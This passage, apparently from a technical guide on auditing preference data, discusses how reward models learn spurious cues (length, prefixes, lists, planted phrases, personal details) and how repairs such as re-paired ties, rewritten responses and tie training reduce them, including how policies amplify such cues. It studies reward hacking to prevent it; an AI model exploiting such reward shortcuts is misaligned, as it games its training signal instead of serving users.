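| Ordinary, best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |

For the DPO policies, RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate by 19 points but the plain win rate by only 2. The policy had mostly learned to write much shorter answers that were about as appealing. This is useful, but ODIN achieved most of the adjusted gain by targeting length alone. There is stronger evidence for a broader repair in best-of-64 selection, where the plain win rate rose by more than 5 points while the answers became 41% shorter.

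The ties made little difference. Without them, the policy's length-adjusted win rate was 0.8 points lower, but its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, was slightly higher (8.44 against 8.31). An auditor who wants a simpler repair could start with the mismatched pairs alone.

### Whether the artifact loses its influence

Besides better scores, Liu and colleagues claim that no causal link from the artifact to the label remains after training on the original and added pairs. In their proof, they argue that such a link would violate two conditions that the added pairs satisfy.

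One condition is that the artifact adds no information about the label once the two responses are known. Length is determined by the text of the responses, so it meets this condition whether or not it influences the label. The other condition is that the artifact adds no information about the label once the contextual signal is known. The added examples meet this condition by design, but the original pairs remain in the data with their original labels. If the people who labelled those pairs favoured long answers, training on them still rewards length.

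The example of quality and length from the start of the audit shows what can remain after this repair. The model judged quality correctly in 75% of pairs, and length pointed to the chosen response in 80%. With β set to 1, the equation that Moya and colleagues derived for DPO gives weights of 0.70 for quality and 0.99 for length. If we add 14 pairs for each original one, with quality and length each favouring either response at random, the weights fall to 0.065 and 0.079. Topic now has the largest weight, but it cancels out when both responses are on topic, and length still outweighs quality.

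This calculation assumes that the model scores quality without regard to the prompt, as it might for grammar or tone. If it scores how well an answer fits the question, training on the mismatched pairs makes it rely more on fit relative to length. The shorter answers from RRM's policies suggest that this happened to a useful extent. A planted opening phrase also affected RRM less than it affected the ordinary reward model.

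The method can also mislabel pairs on qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as safety. Liu and colleagues note that RRM can mark an unsafe response as the winner because it is on topic, or call a safe and an unsafe response a tie. They suggest filtering out added pairs in which the winner is unsafe, or having a model check the new labels against written rules on safety, style and factuality. In subset C of the invented dataset, a recipe with a planted error would become the winner in four of the eight mismatched pairs.

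### Ties between equally good responses

In the calculation above, the ties weakened quality along with length because the responses differed in both. Moya and colleagues use ties in which the two responses are equally good and differ only in the suspected cue. They call adding these to the data tie training. They give each tie a winner at random and train as usual, which on average gives the loss

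tie loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where m is the margin between the two responses. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero, and rises whichever response the model prefers. At a margin of 2 it is 1.13. The model can lower it only by giving the cue less weight, because nothing else distinguishes the responses.

In their linear model of DPO, with a simple assumption about how the cues vary, the share of the cue's original weight that remains is at most

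αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in the cue within those pairs, and s is the same quantity for the ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and s equals λ, at most 75% of the weight remains. If s is five times λ, at most 37.5% remains. Ties with large differences in the cue are therefore worth looking for.

Moya and colleagues tried this on the hotel task described earlier. Accuracy stayed at 92% on pairs like those in training. It rose from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant details no longer tracked quality, and from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed. The 87% is oddly high. A model that simply relied less on these details should do at least as well when they are unrelated to quality as when the correlation is reversed, so something else must have contributed.

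Suppose a judge finds that in 1,800 of subset B's 3,000 pairs, the profile doesn't matter to the question and the two answers are equally good. The auditor can relabel these pairs as ties. If personal details vary as much in these pairs as in the other 1,200, the formula limits the weight on those details within B to 40% of its former value. A tie label removes the reward for needlessly mentioning the user's job, but it doesn't penalise the mention. If the makers consider such an answer worse, they need pairs in which it is the rejected answer.

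### Choosing ties under a budget

Checking that two responses are equally good takes time, so a developer may be able to check only some of the possible ties. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues describe how to choose them. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the cue. They measure reliance as the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin.

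A tie's effect is the product of two factors. The first is how strongly it pushes the model, which for a given difference between the responses is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the model's margin between them. This value is zero when the model scores the responses equally, 0.10 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.76 at a margin of 2. The second is whether the push reduces the model's overall reliance on spurious features after training has readjusted the remaining weights, since some ties increase it.

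For small tie weights, the effects of individual ties add up, so the best k ties are those with the largest estimated effects. Computing these effects takes a lot of compute and requires a measure of the spurious features. Moya and colleagues therefore also propose choosing the ties with the largest margins in either direction, which requires only scoring the responses. If differences in the cue follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs, the expected effect of a tie with margin m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the expected effect of one with a margin of 0.5.

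They tested the selection on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties per task. One task was a new version of the hotel choice. In the other, the safe response in each ordinary pair was the better one and usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without emojis. The table shows accuracy on new pairs in which the cue was unrelated to quality or favored the worse response.

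| Task and cue in the test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, unrelated | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, unrelated | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored 73.4% with unrelated details and 30.5% with reversed ones. A quarter of the ties, chosen by margin, recovered most of the full pool's improvement on hotels and somewhat less of it on emojis. The full pool also lowered accuracy on emoji pairs like those in training, from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is to be expected there because the cue was helpful on those pairs.

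The models in the table were retrained from the original weights. When Moya and colleagues instead continued training the hotel model that had already learned the shortcut, using all 2,000 ties raised its accuracy with reversed details only to 80.2%. Its average squared margin on held-out ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas retraining from the original weights reduced it to 0.5. A developer who adds ties should therefore retrain from the original weights and measure the margin on held-out ties as well as accuracy.

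In these tasks, the researchers changed only details they had defined as irrelevant, so they knew the tied responses were equally good. In real data, tied responses may differ in quality, so choosing ties by margin could do harm. A large margin may mean that the model relies on a cue, or that one response really is better and the tie label is wrong, and the method would select both kinds of tie. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the earlier paper, one participant concedes that tie training can't improve on the best available judgment of quality. An auditor should have people check the ties with the largest margins before using them.

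The theory doesn't cover RRM's ties either, as Moya and colleagues note, because two responses written for different prompts generally differ in substance.

### Wrong answers on the right topic

Ties can weaken a cue, but they can't teach a model which of two answers is better. Nor can mismatched pairs do so reliably. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, prove this for a simplified case with images and captions. Each caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and the share of correct captions, η, is the same for every topic and image. If the rejected caption comes from another image at random, the reward that minimises the loss is, up to a term that depends only on the image,

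log(probability of the topic for this image / probability of the topic overall)

The formula does not depend on correctness, because correct captions are as common among the rejected captions as among the chosen ones. If the rejected caption is instead a copy of the original, edited to make a correct caption incorrect or an incorrect one correct, the best reward scores the correct version higher by log(η / (1 − η)). When 90% of the originals are correct (η = 0.9), this difference is 2.2.

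Their experiments agree with the proof. A two-billion-parameter model trained only on captions from other images was right on 99% of such pairs, but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, no better than the untrained model's 56.3%. Training on altered captions of the same image gave 58.2%. The gain is small, but the comparison shows that a model can score almost perfectly on mismatched pairs without improving on the benchmark.

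Mismatched text is sometimes more informative. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models to prefer the real continuation of a web document to continuations of other documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text, without human labels, steadily raised scores on both versions of RewardBench. This may be because mathematical passages are often similar in topic, so a model has to follow the argument to tell which continuation belongs.

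A hard negative is a rejected response that addresses the right prompt but has a flaw that is hard to spot. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) gets hard negatives by sampling four wrong answers to each problem from the model itself. If the problem is too easy for the model to get wrong, the method changes an operator or a sign in a correct answer. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) uses a verifier to find faulty solutions to which the model assigns high probability and that closely resemble a good one. For tasks involving planning and tools, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes making small edits to high-scoring attempts, leaving the recorded tool calls unchanged and aiming to introduce one fault at a time.

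Harder negatives seem to help policies too. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model trained with repeated rounds of DPO on school mathematics did better the harder its negatives were. On general requests, lowering the sampling temperature made the negatives harder and the policy better, until the responses became too similar.

These pairs can bring back the problem of recognisable writers. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a study of training data for search systems, found generic, encyclopedic content in 88.8% of bad machine-written negatives and 63.8% of good ones. The bad ones also tended to follow a template and were more uniform and formal than real documents. When Li and colleagues trained a model to prefer human captions to machine-written ones, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. For their main method they therefore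 used simple string edits, such as changing "red fence" to "blue fence".

Even careful edits can still leave a length bias. Two thirds of the edited pairs had captions of exactly equal length, yet the trained reward favoured short responses in one size of model and long responses in another. Pairs of equal length provide no evidence about how to treat length. To remove a length cue, an auditor needs pairs in which length varies without predicting the winner, and ties provide such pairs.

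Edited errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Li and colleagues' reward models ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they couldn't identify the most truthful of 16 captions written by the policy. A reward model trained on the policy's own correct and incorrect outputs did better. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower among its selections than in the policy's default output. The same object check had supplied some of the training labels, so this result doesn't show that the selected captions were more accurate in general.

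### Checks on the repaired data

Suppose the auditor applies RRM's rules to the 4,000 human-labelled pairs in subset A, which adds 32,000 mismatched pairs and 24,000 ties before any filtering. The auditor first runs the word-overlap rule on the mismatched pairs, using the prompt as the source text. If the response that shares more words with the prompt is preferred in 95% of them, the repair has added about 30,000 examples that reward copying.

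One remedy is to take the off-topic responses from similar prompts. A question about boiling eggs could get an answer about poaching them, which uses most of the same words. The auditor then has to check a sample of the labels, because an answer to a similar question may also suit the original. In subset B, the auditor should run the rule on the profile separately. Re-pairing rewards copying from the profile even more, since responses written for other users will mention other jobs and cities.

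The second check uses held-out pairs in which both responses are on topic but differ in quality. These pairs need a separate score, because a score combined with the mismatched pairs would hide almost any change in accuracy on them. If the repaired model is right on 99% of mismatched pairs and 68% of the original human-labelled ones, its accuracy on all pairs with a winner is 95.6%. If it lost all ability to judge quality and fell to 50% on the original pairs, the combined accuracy would still be 93.6%. The auditor should compare the on-topic score before and after the repair, and reduce the share of mismatched pairs if the score has fallen.

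## Repairing the data with rewritten responses

Re-pairing and ties reuse existing text, so a model can't learn from them what a better answer to the same question would look like. For that, the auditor needs new responses. A person or a model takes an existing response and changes only the quality that should decide the label, such as accuracy. If the two versions have the same length, tone and formatting, those features can't predict which is better. But rewriting leaves its own traces, which the trained model can learn as new spurious cues.

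### Edits that reverse a label

Researchers developed the method for text classification, where they call the results counterfactually augmented data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, without making unnecessary changes. The workers had no reason to change words like "horror", which was more common in negative reviews, or "romantic", which was more common in positive ones. In the combined data, such words appeared about equally often under both labels, so they no longer predicted the label.

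A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews was right on 80.0% of other originals but only 51.0% of revised ones. Adding revised versions of the training reviews raised these scores to 83.7% and 87.3%. Adding the same number of originals instead gave 85.1% and 54.3%, so the improvement on revised reviews didn't come from having more data. The benefit carried over to other kinds of text, such as Amazon product reviews, where BERT scored 85.1% after training on the combined data and 80.0% after training on an equal number of originals.

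Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether BERT could tell revised reviews from originals, and it did so 77.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. This detectable difference was fairly harmless because the workers had revised equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so knowing that a review had been revised did not help predict its label.

### Narrow edits teach narrow rules

Later results were less encouraging. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a premise about two children eating pizza. If a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, the label changes from entailment to contradiction. The word "two" now appears under both labels, just as "horror" did, so a model can learn to ignore it. The model may then miss the contradiction when a hypothesis mentions three children.

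The model therefore cannot distinguish a genuine feature that nobody edits from a spurious one. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that training on edits that cover too few of the genuine features can be worse than not augmenting the data.

They found the same problem in natural language inference. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. The table compares training on edits that only inserted words with training on ordinary SNLI examples.

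| Type of edit in the test | Trained on insertions | Trained on ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | 79.3% | 74.9% |
| Replacing words | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Changing a negation | 55.0% | 69.3% |

Mixing more types of edits while keeping the total at 1,400 improved accuracy on MultiNLI. Collecting more edits from the same workers helped much less, probably because they kept making the same kinds of changes.

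The edits also made negation an even better predictor of contradiction than in the original data, because workers often created a contradiction by adding a word like "not". On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training data to 55.7% with edited data. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) reports that in simulations, adding counterexamples improved performance on similar examples, but with fewer than 100,000 of them, models still failed when only the intended feature was present.

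Subset C of the invented dataset could have this fault. If the second model usually damages an answer by changing a number, a reward model can learn to rely on numbers and give less weight to false names or missing warnings. The auditor should sort a few hundred of the damaged copies by type of error before adding more.

### Machine edits with a filter

Language models made edits cheaper and more varied. In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) split each premise into short phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time, and asked GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the premise's relation to the hypothesis would change. They generated far more edits than they needed and filtered them twice.

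Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to remove edits that repeated the instructions, shared too many words with the hypothesis, or relied on common negation words. They then used a separate inference model to estimate how much each edit had raised the probability of the intended label, and kept the edits with large increases. In a sample of 510, human annotators agreed with the intended label 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the edits by Kaushik and colleagues' workers.

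Adding the filtered data to a 100,000-example subset of SNLI improved accuracy on all seven robustness tests, by 2.1 to 8.4 points. Training on the 75,000 DISCO examples alone also beat training on the larger subset on all seven, so the gain didn't depend on having more data. However, the filter rules can remove only the cues someone has listed, and the inference model will tend to reject valid edits that it misclassifies, which may be the most useful ones for training a new model.

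### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to preference pairs. Its method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that a good answer needs. When the question asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the attributes were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

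The same model then rewrites the responses, one attribute at a time. It makes a worse version of the chosen response and pairs it with the original, which is labelled as preferred. It also makes a better version of the rejected response and pairs it with the original, which is labelled as rejected. Each pair in the dataset can therefore yield five worse versions and five better ones. Another prompt checks that each rewrite changed only the intended attribute.

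In the global warming example, the edit meant to reduce accuracy replaced the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with one that they make the sky brighter. Some edits also changed attributes they weren't meant to change. To reduce clarity, Gemini deleted the explanation of how the gases cause warming, which also made the answer less complete, yet the edit passed the check. The choice of which attributes are causally relevant is also a model's opinion. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes them as attributes that are causally relevant or that the model considers causally relevant.

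Because an edit can change features it wasn't meant to change, Crome, like RRM, also pairs two responses with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In Crome, the two can be an original response and its rewrite, as well as two original responses.

Srivastava and colleagues then filter the additions as RRM does, with the same thresholds. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. The reward model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the original and edited pairs plus λ times the tie loss on the ties, with λ set to 1. The tie loss is the one that Moya and colleagues use. (The paper's main equation has an extra minus sign, which would reward the model for breaking ties.)

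### Where Crome gained and lost

Srivastava and colleagues also trained RRM and an ordinary reward model on UltraFeedback. They tested pairwise models, which read both responses together, and Bradley–Terry models, which score each response separately. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent for the models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
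|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Separate scores, ordinary | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| Separate scores, RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Separate scores, Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

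Crome's largest and most consistent gains over RRM were on Safety, where it scored 6.5 to 12.4 points higher across three base models and both designs. It did slightly worse than RRM on Chat in five of the six comparisons, by up to 2.2 points, and worse on Chat Hard in three, by up to 3.3. The Chat Hard losses make sense because RRM's mismatched pairs resemble many of the Chat Hard pairs, whereas both responses in Crome's ties are off topic.

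The pairwise Crome model also scored 72.71% on a reconstruction of reWordBench, which rewords or reformats the RewardBench pairs, compared with 64.68% for RRM. But the less robust model again scored higher on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where RRM scored 75.20% and Crome 74.02%.

Some of Crome's advantage may come from Gemini's knowledge, since every upgraded or damaged copy reflects Gemini's judgment of what makes an answer good. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues repeated the pairwise experiment using an open-weight model, Gemma-3-27B, to choose the attributes and write the edits. Crome still beat RRM, by 85.15% to 82.53% on RewardBench and by 67.90% to 64.68% on reWordBench. They take this as a sign that the method's strength goes beyond the rewriter's knowledge. That is fair, but the lead over RRM was about half as large as with Gemini on RewardBench and 40% as large on reWordBench,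 so the rewriter evidently matters a great deal. With Gemma, Crome also scored below RRM on Chat Hard, 68.75% to 72.04%.

The gains carried over to choosing among a policy's responses. When each reward model picked the best of 32 responses to the RewardBench prompts, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied.

### Four kinds of neutral pair

Srivastava and colleagues compared four ways of adding ties to the edited pairs:

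- **Unrelated question:** two responses to one question, attached to another.
- **Paraphrase:** a response and a reworded copy with the same meaning.
- **Aligned content:** the chosen response and a rewrite of the rejected one that matches its content but keeps the rejected one's style.
- **Mixture:** equal numbers of unrelated-question and aligned-content ties.

All four did better than edited pairs without ties. Unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, and aligned content the best on reWordBench.

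The difference probably reflects what the model can learn from each kind of tie. Srivastava and colleagues explain that if a model has learned to reward bullet points, it learns from unrelated-question ties to reward them only in relevant answers. But in most real comparisons both answers are relevant, so the model could still reward bullet points there. Aligned-content ties keep both responses on topic, so they can weaken the cue's effect in those comparisons. However, the rewrite may not match the chosen response's content exactly, which would make the tie label wrong.

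### Does rewritten text win?

Crome's upgrades put rewritten text on the winning side and its damaged copies put rewritten text on the losing side. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, recognising Gemini's rewriting doesn't help a model predict the label. With u upgrades and d damaged pairs, the rule "the rewritten response wins" has an accuracy of

u / (u + d)

Crome generates five upgrades and five damaged copies for each original pair, but the later checks can upset this balance. In the global warming example, all five damaged copies passed the quality check but only four of the five upgrades did. The filter then removes pairs that the ordinary reward model already ranks correctly with high confidence. If that model detects deliberate damage more easily than modest improvement, a larger share of the upgrades than of the damaged copies will survive.

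Suppose 1,000 upgrades and 1,000 damaged pairs enter the filter, and 700 upgrades and 300 damaged pairs remain. Always choosing the rewritten text would now be correct for 70% of the pairs. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a reward model that could use only this cue would learn to score rewritten text log(70/30), or about 0.85, above the original. The developers could restore the balance by dropping 400 upgrades at random or by giving each upgrade three sevenths of the weight of a damaged pair.

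Srivastava and colleagues don't report how many pairs of each kind survived, so the paper doesn't establish whether Crome has this cue. Their theoretical analysis shows that edits to one attribute at a time can identify what each attribute is worth, even with many spurious features, assuming that an edit leaves every spurious feature unchanged. A trace of the rewriter breaks that assumption in every edited pair, so the analysis doesn't settle the question either. Crome's unrelated-question ties may weaken a general preference for rewritten text, but a preference that applies only to relevant answers could remain, as with the bullet points.

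Upgrades and damaging edits also have to balance within each kind of edit. If most surviving accuracy edits are upgrades and most surviving conciseness edits do damage, the totals can be equal while the kind of edit still predicts the label. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to retrain reward models had no balance at all, because the rewritten response lost every time.

Even in perfectly balanced data, text that a model has made worse on purpose may sound different from text it has tried to improve, which could give away the preferred response. A possible remedy is based on Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting a response twice. The editor damages a good response and then repairs the damaged copy, and the auditor pairs the repaired version with the damaged one. Because both have been through the same editor, signs of editing are a much weaker guide to which one is preferred.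 The auditor still has to check that the second rewrite removed the error.

### Prefixes that change the winner

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* is perhaps the clearest published example of a repair that leaves a new cue. In it, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of responses and measured how reward models reacted. They used two measures:

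winrate deviation = share of cases in which a response with prefix 1 beats the same response with prefix 2 − ½

accuracy deviation = accuracy with prefix 1 on the better response and prefix 2 on the worse − accuracy without prefixes

The winrate deviation compares responses that are identical apart from the prefix, so a model unaffected by the prefix should score about zero. The accuracy deviation measures whether the prefixes change which of two different responses wins.

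Their main example is a reward model based on Llama 2 7B. They trained it on pairs of responses from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, where the response with more upvotes counts as the better one. Without prefixes, it picked the better response 79% of the time.

| Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 | Winrate deviation | Accuracy deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | +0.488 | +9.0 points |
| None | "I am a woman." | −0.488 | −18.0 points |
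| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +0.405 | +5.8 points |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −0.405 | −9.2 points |
| "I am black." | None | +0.494 | +8.0 points |
| None | "I am black." | −0.494 | −15.2 points |

In 98.8% of cases, the model preferred a response that began "I am a woman." to the same response without that sentence. Adding the sentence only to the worse response cut accuracy from 79% to about 61%. On a human resources forum, adding "I am a man." to the start of the better response and "I am a woman." to the start of the worse one lowered accuracy to 47%, below chance.

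The training data seem to be the main source. Before preference training, the base models Kumar and colleagues tested preferred different prefixes. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured similar prefixes and ranked responses without a prefix lowest. On Anthropic's preference data, where machines wrote the responses, the trained models generally preferred no prefix to a statement of gender.

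To repair the bias, Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each training pair, added randomly chosen prefixes to both responses in each copy, and kept the original label. Accuracy deviations fell substantially, and the preference between "I am a woman." and "I am a man." nearly disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with statements about gender did.

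However, the repaired models now markedly preferred responses with no prefix, the option that models trained on the same Reddit data had previously preferred least. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as the models getting better at recognising unnecessary information. That may be right, since an unprompted statement of gender rarely improves legal advice. But their method assumes that a prefix doesn't change people's preferences, so the models should be indifferent to it. If developers want that indifference, the repair has introduced a new spurious cue, the absence of a prefix, in place of the old one.

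The labels don't explain the new preference, because each prefix was as likely to be added to the chosen response as to the rejected one. Random prefixes discourage a strong preference, which would cause ranking errors in training, but they barely discourage a weak one, and a weak one is enough to produce a large winrate deviation. If a model always adds 0.01 to the reward of a response without a prefix, that response will always beat its prefixed copy, while accuracy on ordinary pairs will hardly change. The lower accuracy deviations suggest that the remaining preference is fairly weak. The average margin shift would show how weak, and adding pairs of each response and its prefixed copy, labelled as ties, would train the model to score the two equally.

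### Rewriting subsets B and C

In subset C of the invented dataset, the imbalance is as extreme as possible because the edited response always loses. The auditor therefore adds training pairs in which the edited response wins. In these pairs, it is a checked correction of a real mistake by the main model, as in the reversed test pairs.

The safest approach is for two editors to each write both corrections and damaged copies. If the second model wrote 1,400 damaged copies and a third model wrote 1,400 corrections, the rule "the edited response wins" would score 50%, but a model trained on the pairs could still pick the winner in every pair the third model edited by recognising that editor. Instead, each editor writes 700 corrections and 700 damaged copies, covering the same types of error. The auditor counts them after all filtering, because filtering can unbalance the set.

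Subset B needs another kind of edit. An editor can add the user's job to an answer about wine stains, and the auditor can mark that version as rejected to teach the model that irrelevant personal details make an answer worse. If the chosen answer is left untouched, the edited text is again the rejected one, so the same editor should also rephrase the chosen answer without adding anything. The auditor also includes similar pairs in which the profile matters and the answer that uses it is chosen, so that the model doesn't learn that any personal detail is bad.

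The human-labelled pairs in subset A serve as controls. Most stay unchanged, so that the model still trains on ordinary text. In a few hundred others, an editor rephrases one response without changing its quality, and the label stays the same. The editor rephrases the chosen response in half of these pairs and the rejected response in the other half.

The auditor then repeats the earlier tests on each subset. Suppose a classifier can still tell edited responses from originals in C 80% of the time, but choosing the response it classifies as edited picks the winner in only 51% of pairs. As with the revised film reviews, the edited text is recognisable but doesn't predict the label. Suppose also that response-only accuracy on C has fallen from 88% to 66%. The remaining 16 points above chance could come from errors that are obvious without the question, or from a difference between how the editors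 damage text and how they correct it.

To find out which, the auditor trains a reward model on the repaired data and tests it on pairs of unedited answers from the main model, one correct and one with a natural mistake. The auditor also tests it on new edited pairs, made by repeating the controlled edits with a model that was not used in the repair. If accuracy rises on the new edited pairs but not on the natural mistakes, the reward model has probably learned how the editors make errors, and more edits of the same kind are unlikely to help.

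## Checking what the trained policy has learned

A reward model can do well on prepared pairs and still produce a policy with an unwanted habit. The pairs contain a fixed set of responses, whereas training searches everything the policy might write for whatever scores highest. This can make a cue common even if it adds only a little to the reward, so the auditor also has to examine what the policy writes.

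### How selection and training amplify a cue

The simplest search is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N responses and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each response has a probability p of containing a cue, and the reward model always scores responses with the cue above those without it. The selected response then lacks the cue only if all N responses lack it, so

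share of selected responses with the cue = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 5% of the policy's responses contain the cue, about 34% of the selected responses contain it at N = 8, and about 96% at N = 64.

This is a limiting case, because a real reward model also rewards other things. If the rest of the reward is normally distributed and the cue adds one standard deviation to it, the share is about 14% at N = 8 and 29% at N = 64. If the reward model ignores the cue, the share stays at 5% for any N.

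Training can amplify a cue further. In the equation behind DPO, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), apart from a factor that depends only on the prompt. If a cue adds b to the reward r whatever else the response contains, the odds of the cue are multiplied by exp(b/β). A bonus of 0.2 is weak, since a response with the cue would win only 55% of comparisons against otherwise equal responses. But with β = 0.1, it raises the share of responses containing the cue from 5% to 28%. If developers train for three rounds, each time using the latest policy as the new reference model, the share passes 95%. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, but it moves the share in the same direction.

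### A planted phrase

Liu and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test RRM, their re-pairing method. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of about 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data.

They then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and added the phrase to each response with a fixed probability. The table gives the share of selected responses that would contain the phrase if the reward model ignored it or always favoured it, calculated from the formula above.

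| Probability of adding the phrase | Phrase ignored | Always favoured, N = 8 | Always favoured, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Liu and colleagues present the measured shares as graphs, without exact figures, and describe RRM's selections as "more robust" than the ordinary model's. They report the same for an emoji, after repeating the experiment with both bold type and the emoji planted in the training data. Because they added the phrase at random, responses with it were no better on average than those without it, so a reward model unaffected by the phrase would have selected responses containing it at the rate they added it. "More robust" means that RRM came closer to this rate, which is evidence that the repair weakened the cue but not that it removed it.

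### Planted lists and bold type

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced planted cues from preference pairs to trained policies. They started with UltraFeedback pairs that contained no lists or bold type, then added a few hundred pairs in which the chosen response had one of these formats and the rejected response was the same text without it.

The test for each reward model used 200 pairs of responses that differed only in format. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the list from 51% to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the share from 57.5% to 88%.

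They then used the reward models to select the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and trained Llama-3-8B-it on these pairs with DPO. All the resulting policies used more lists and bold type than the starting model, even the baseline policy, whose reward model had seen no planted pairs. Removing a format from the preference data therefore didn't stop the policy from using it more. Planting still increased the use of both formats beyond this baseline when the reward model was trained on both kinds of planted pair.

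The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new responses for the reward model to judge. One round of this online DPO, which started from a model that used these formats less, had about as much effect with 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO had with 60,000. Later rounds increased the effect, so the auditor should measure a suspected cue after every round.

### Training against a list of shortcuts

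Ye and colleagues tried to prevent these habits by changing how the reward model learns. Their method, called PRISM but unrelated to the ratings dataset of that name, measures each response on a list of suspected shortcuts. A program measures length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery and tone. The training loss is

−log σ(margin − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each feature)

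K is close to 1 when the two responses are similar on the listed features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting λ₁K trains the model towards a larger margin on pairs where these features can't explain the label. The other term penalises rewards that rise or fall with a listed feature. The list includes GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, so this penalty could make the model less likely to reward helpful answers.

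Ye and colleagues tested policies by using four reward models (their own, an ordinary one, ODIN and RRM) to select the best of eight responses and to label pairs for DPO. With Gemma-9B policies and AlpacaEval prompts, they report, again in graphs, higher win rates and moderate response lengths for their method. They conclude that it reduces policies' reliance on shortcuts, but length was the only shortcut among their main measures, and an auditor would also want to know whether the policies flattered users less.

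Their reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench, yet it ranked only 46.9% of the Hard pairs correctly. Both can be true because a correlation across responses to many prompts can be near zero even if the model usually gives a higher score to the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

### Personal details where they don't belong

Several studies from 2026 examine assistants that bring up stored information about a user when it isn't needed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with nine stored memories about the person and once with none.

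When the instructions told the model to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged it to use them whenever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers chose questions where the memories changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

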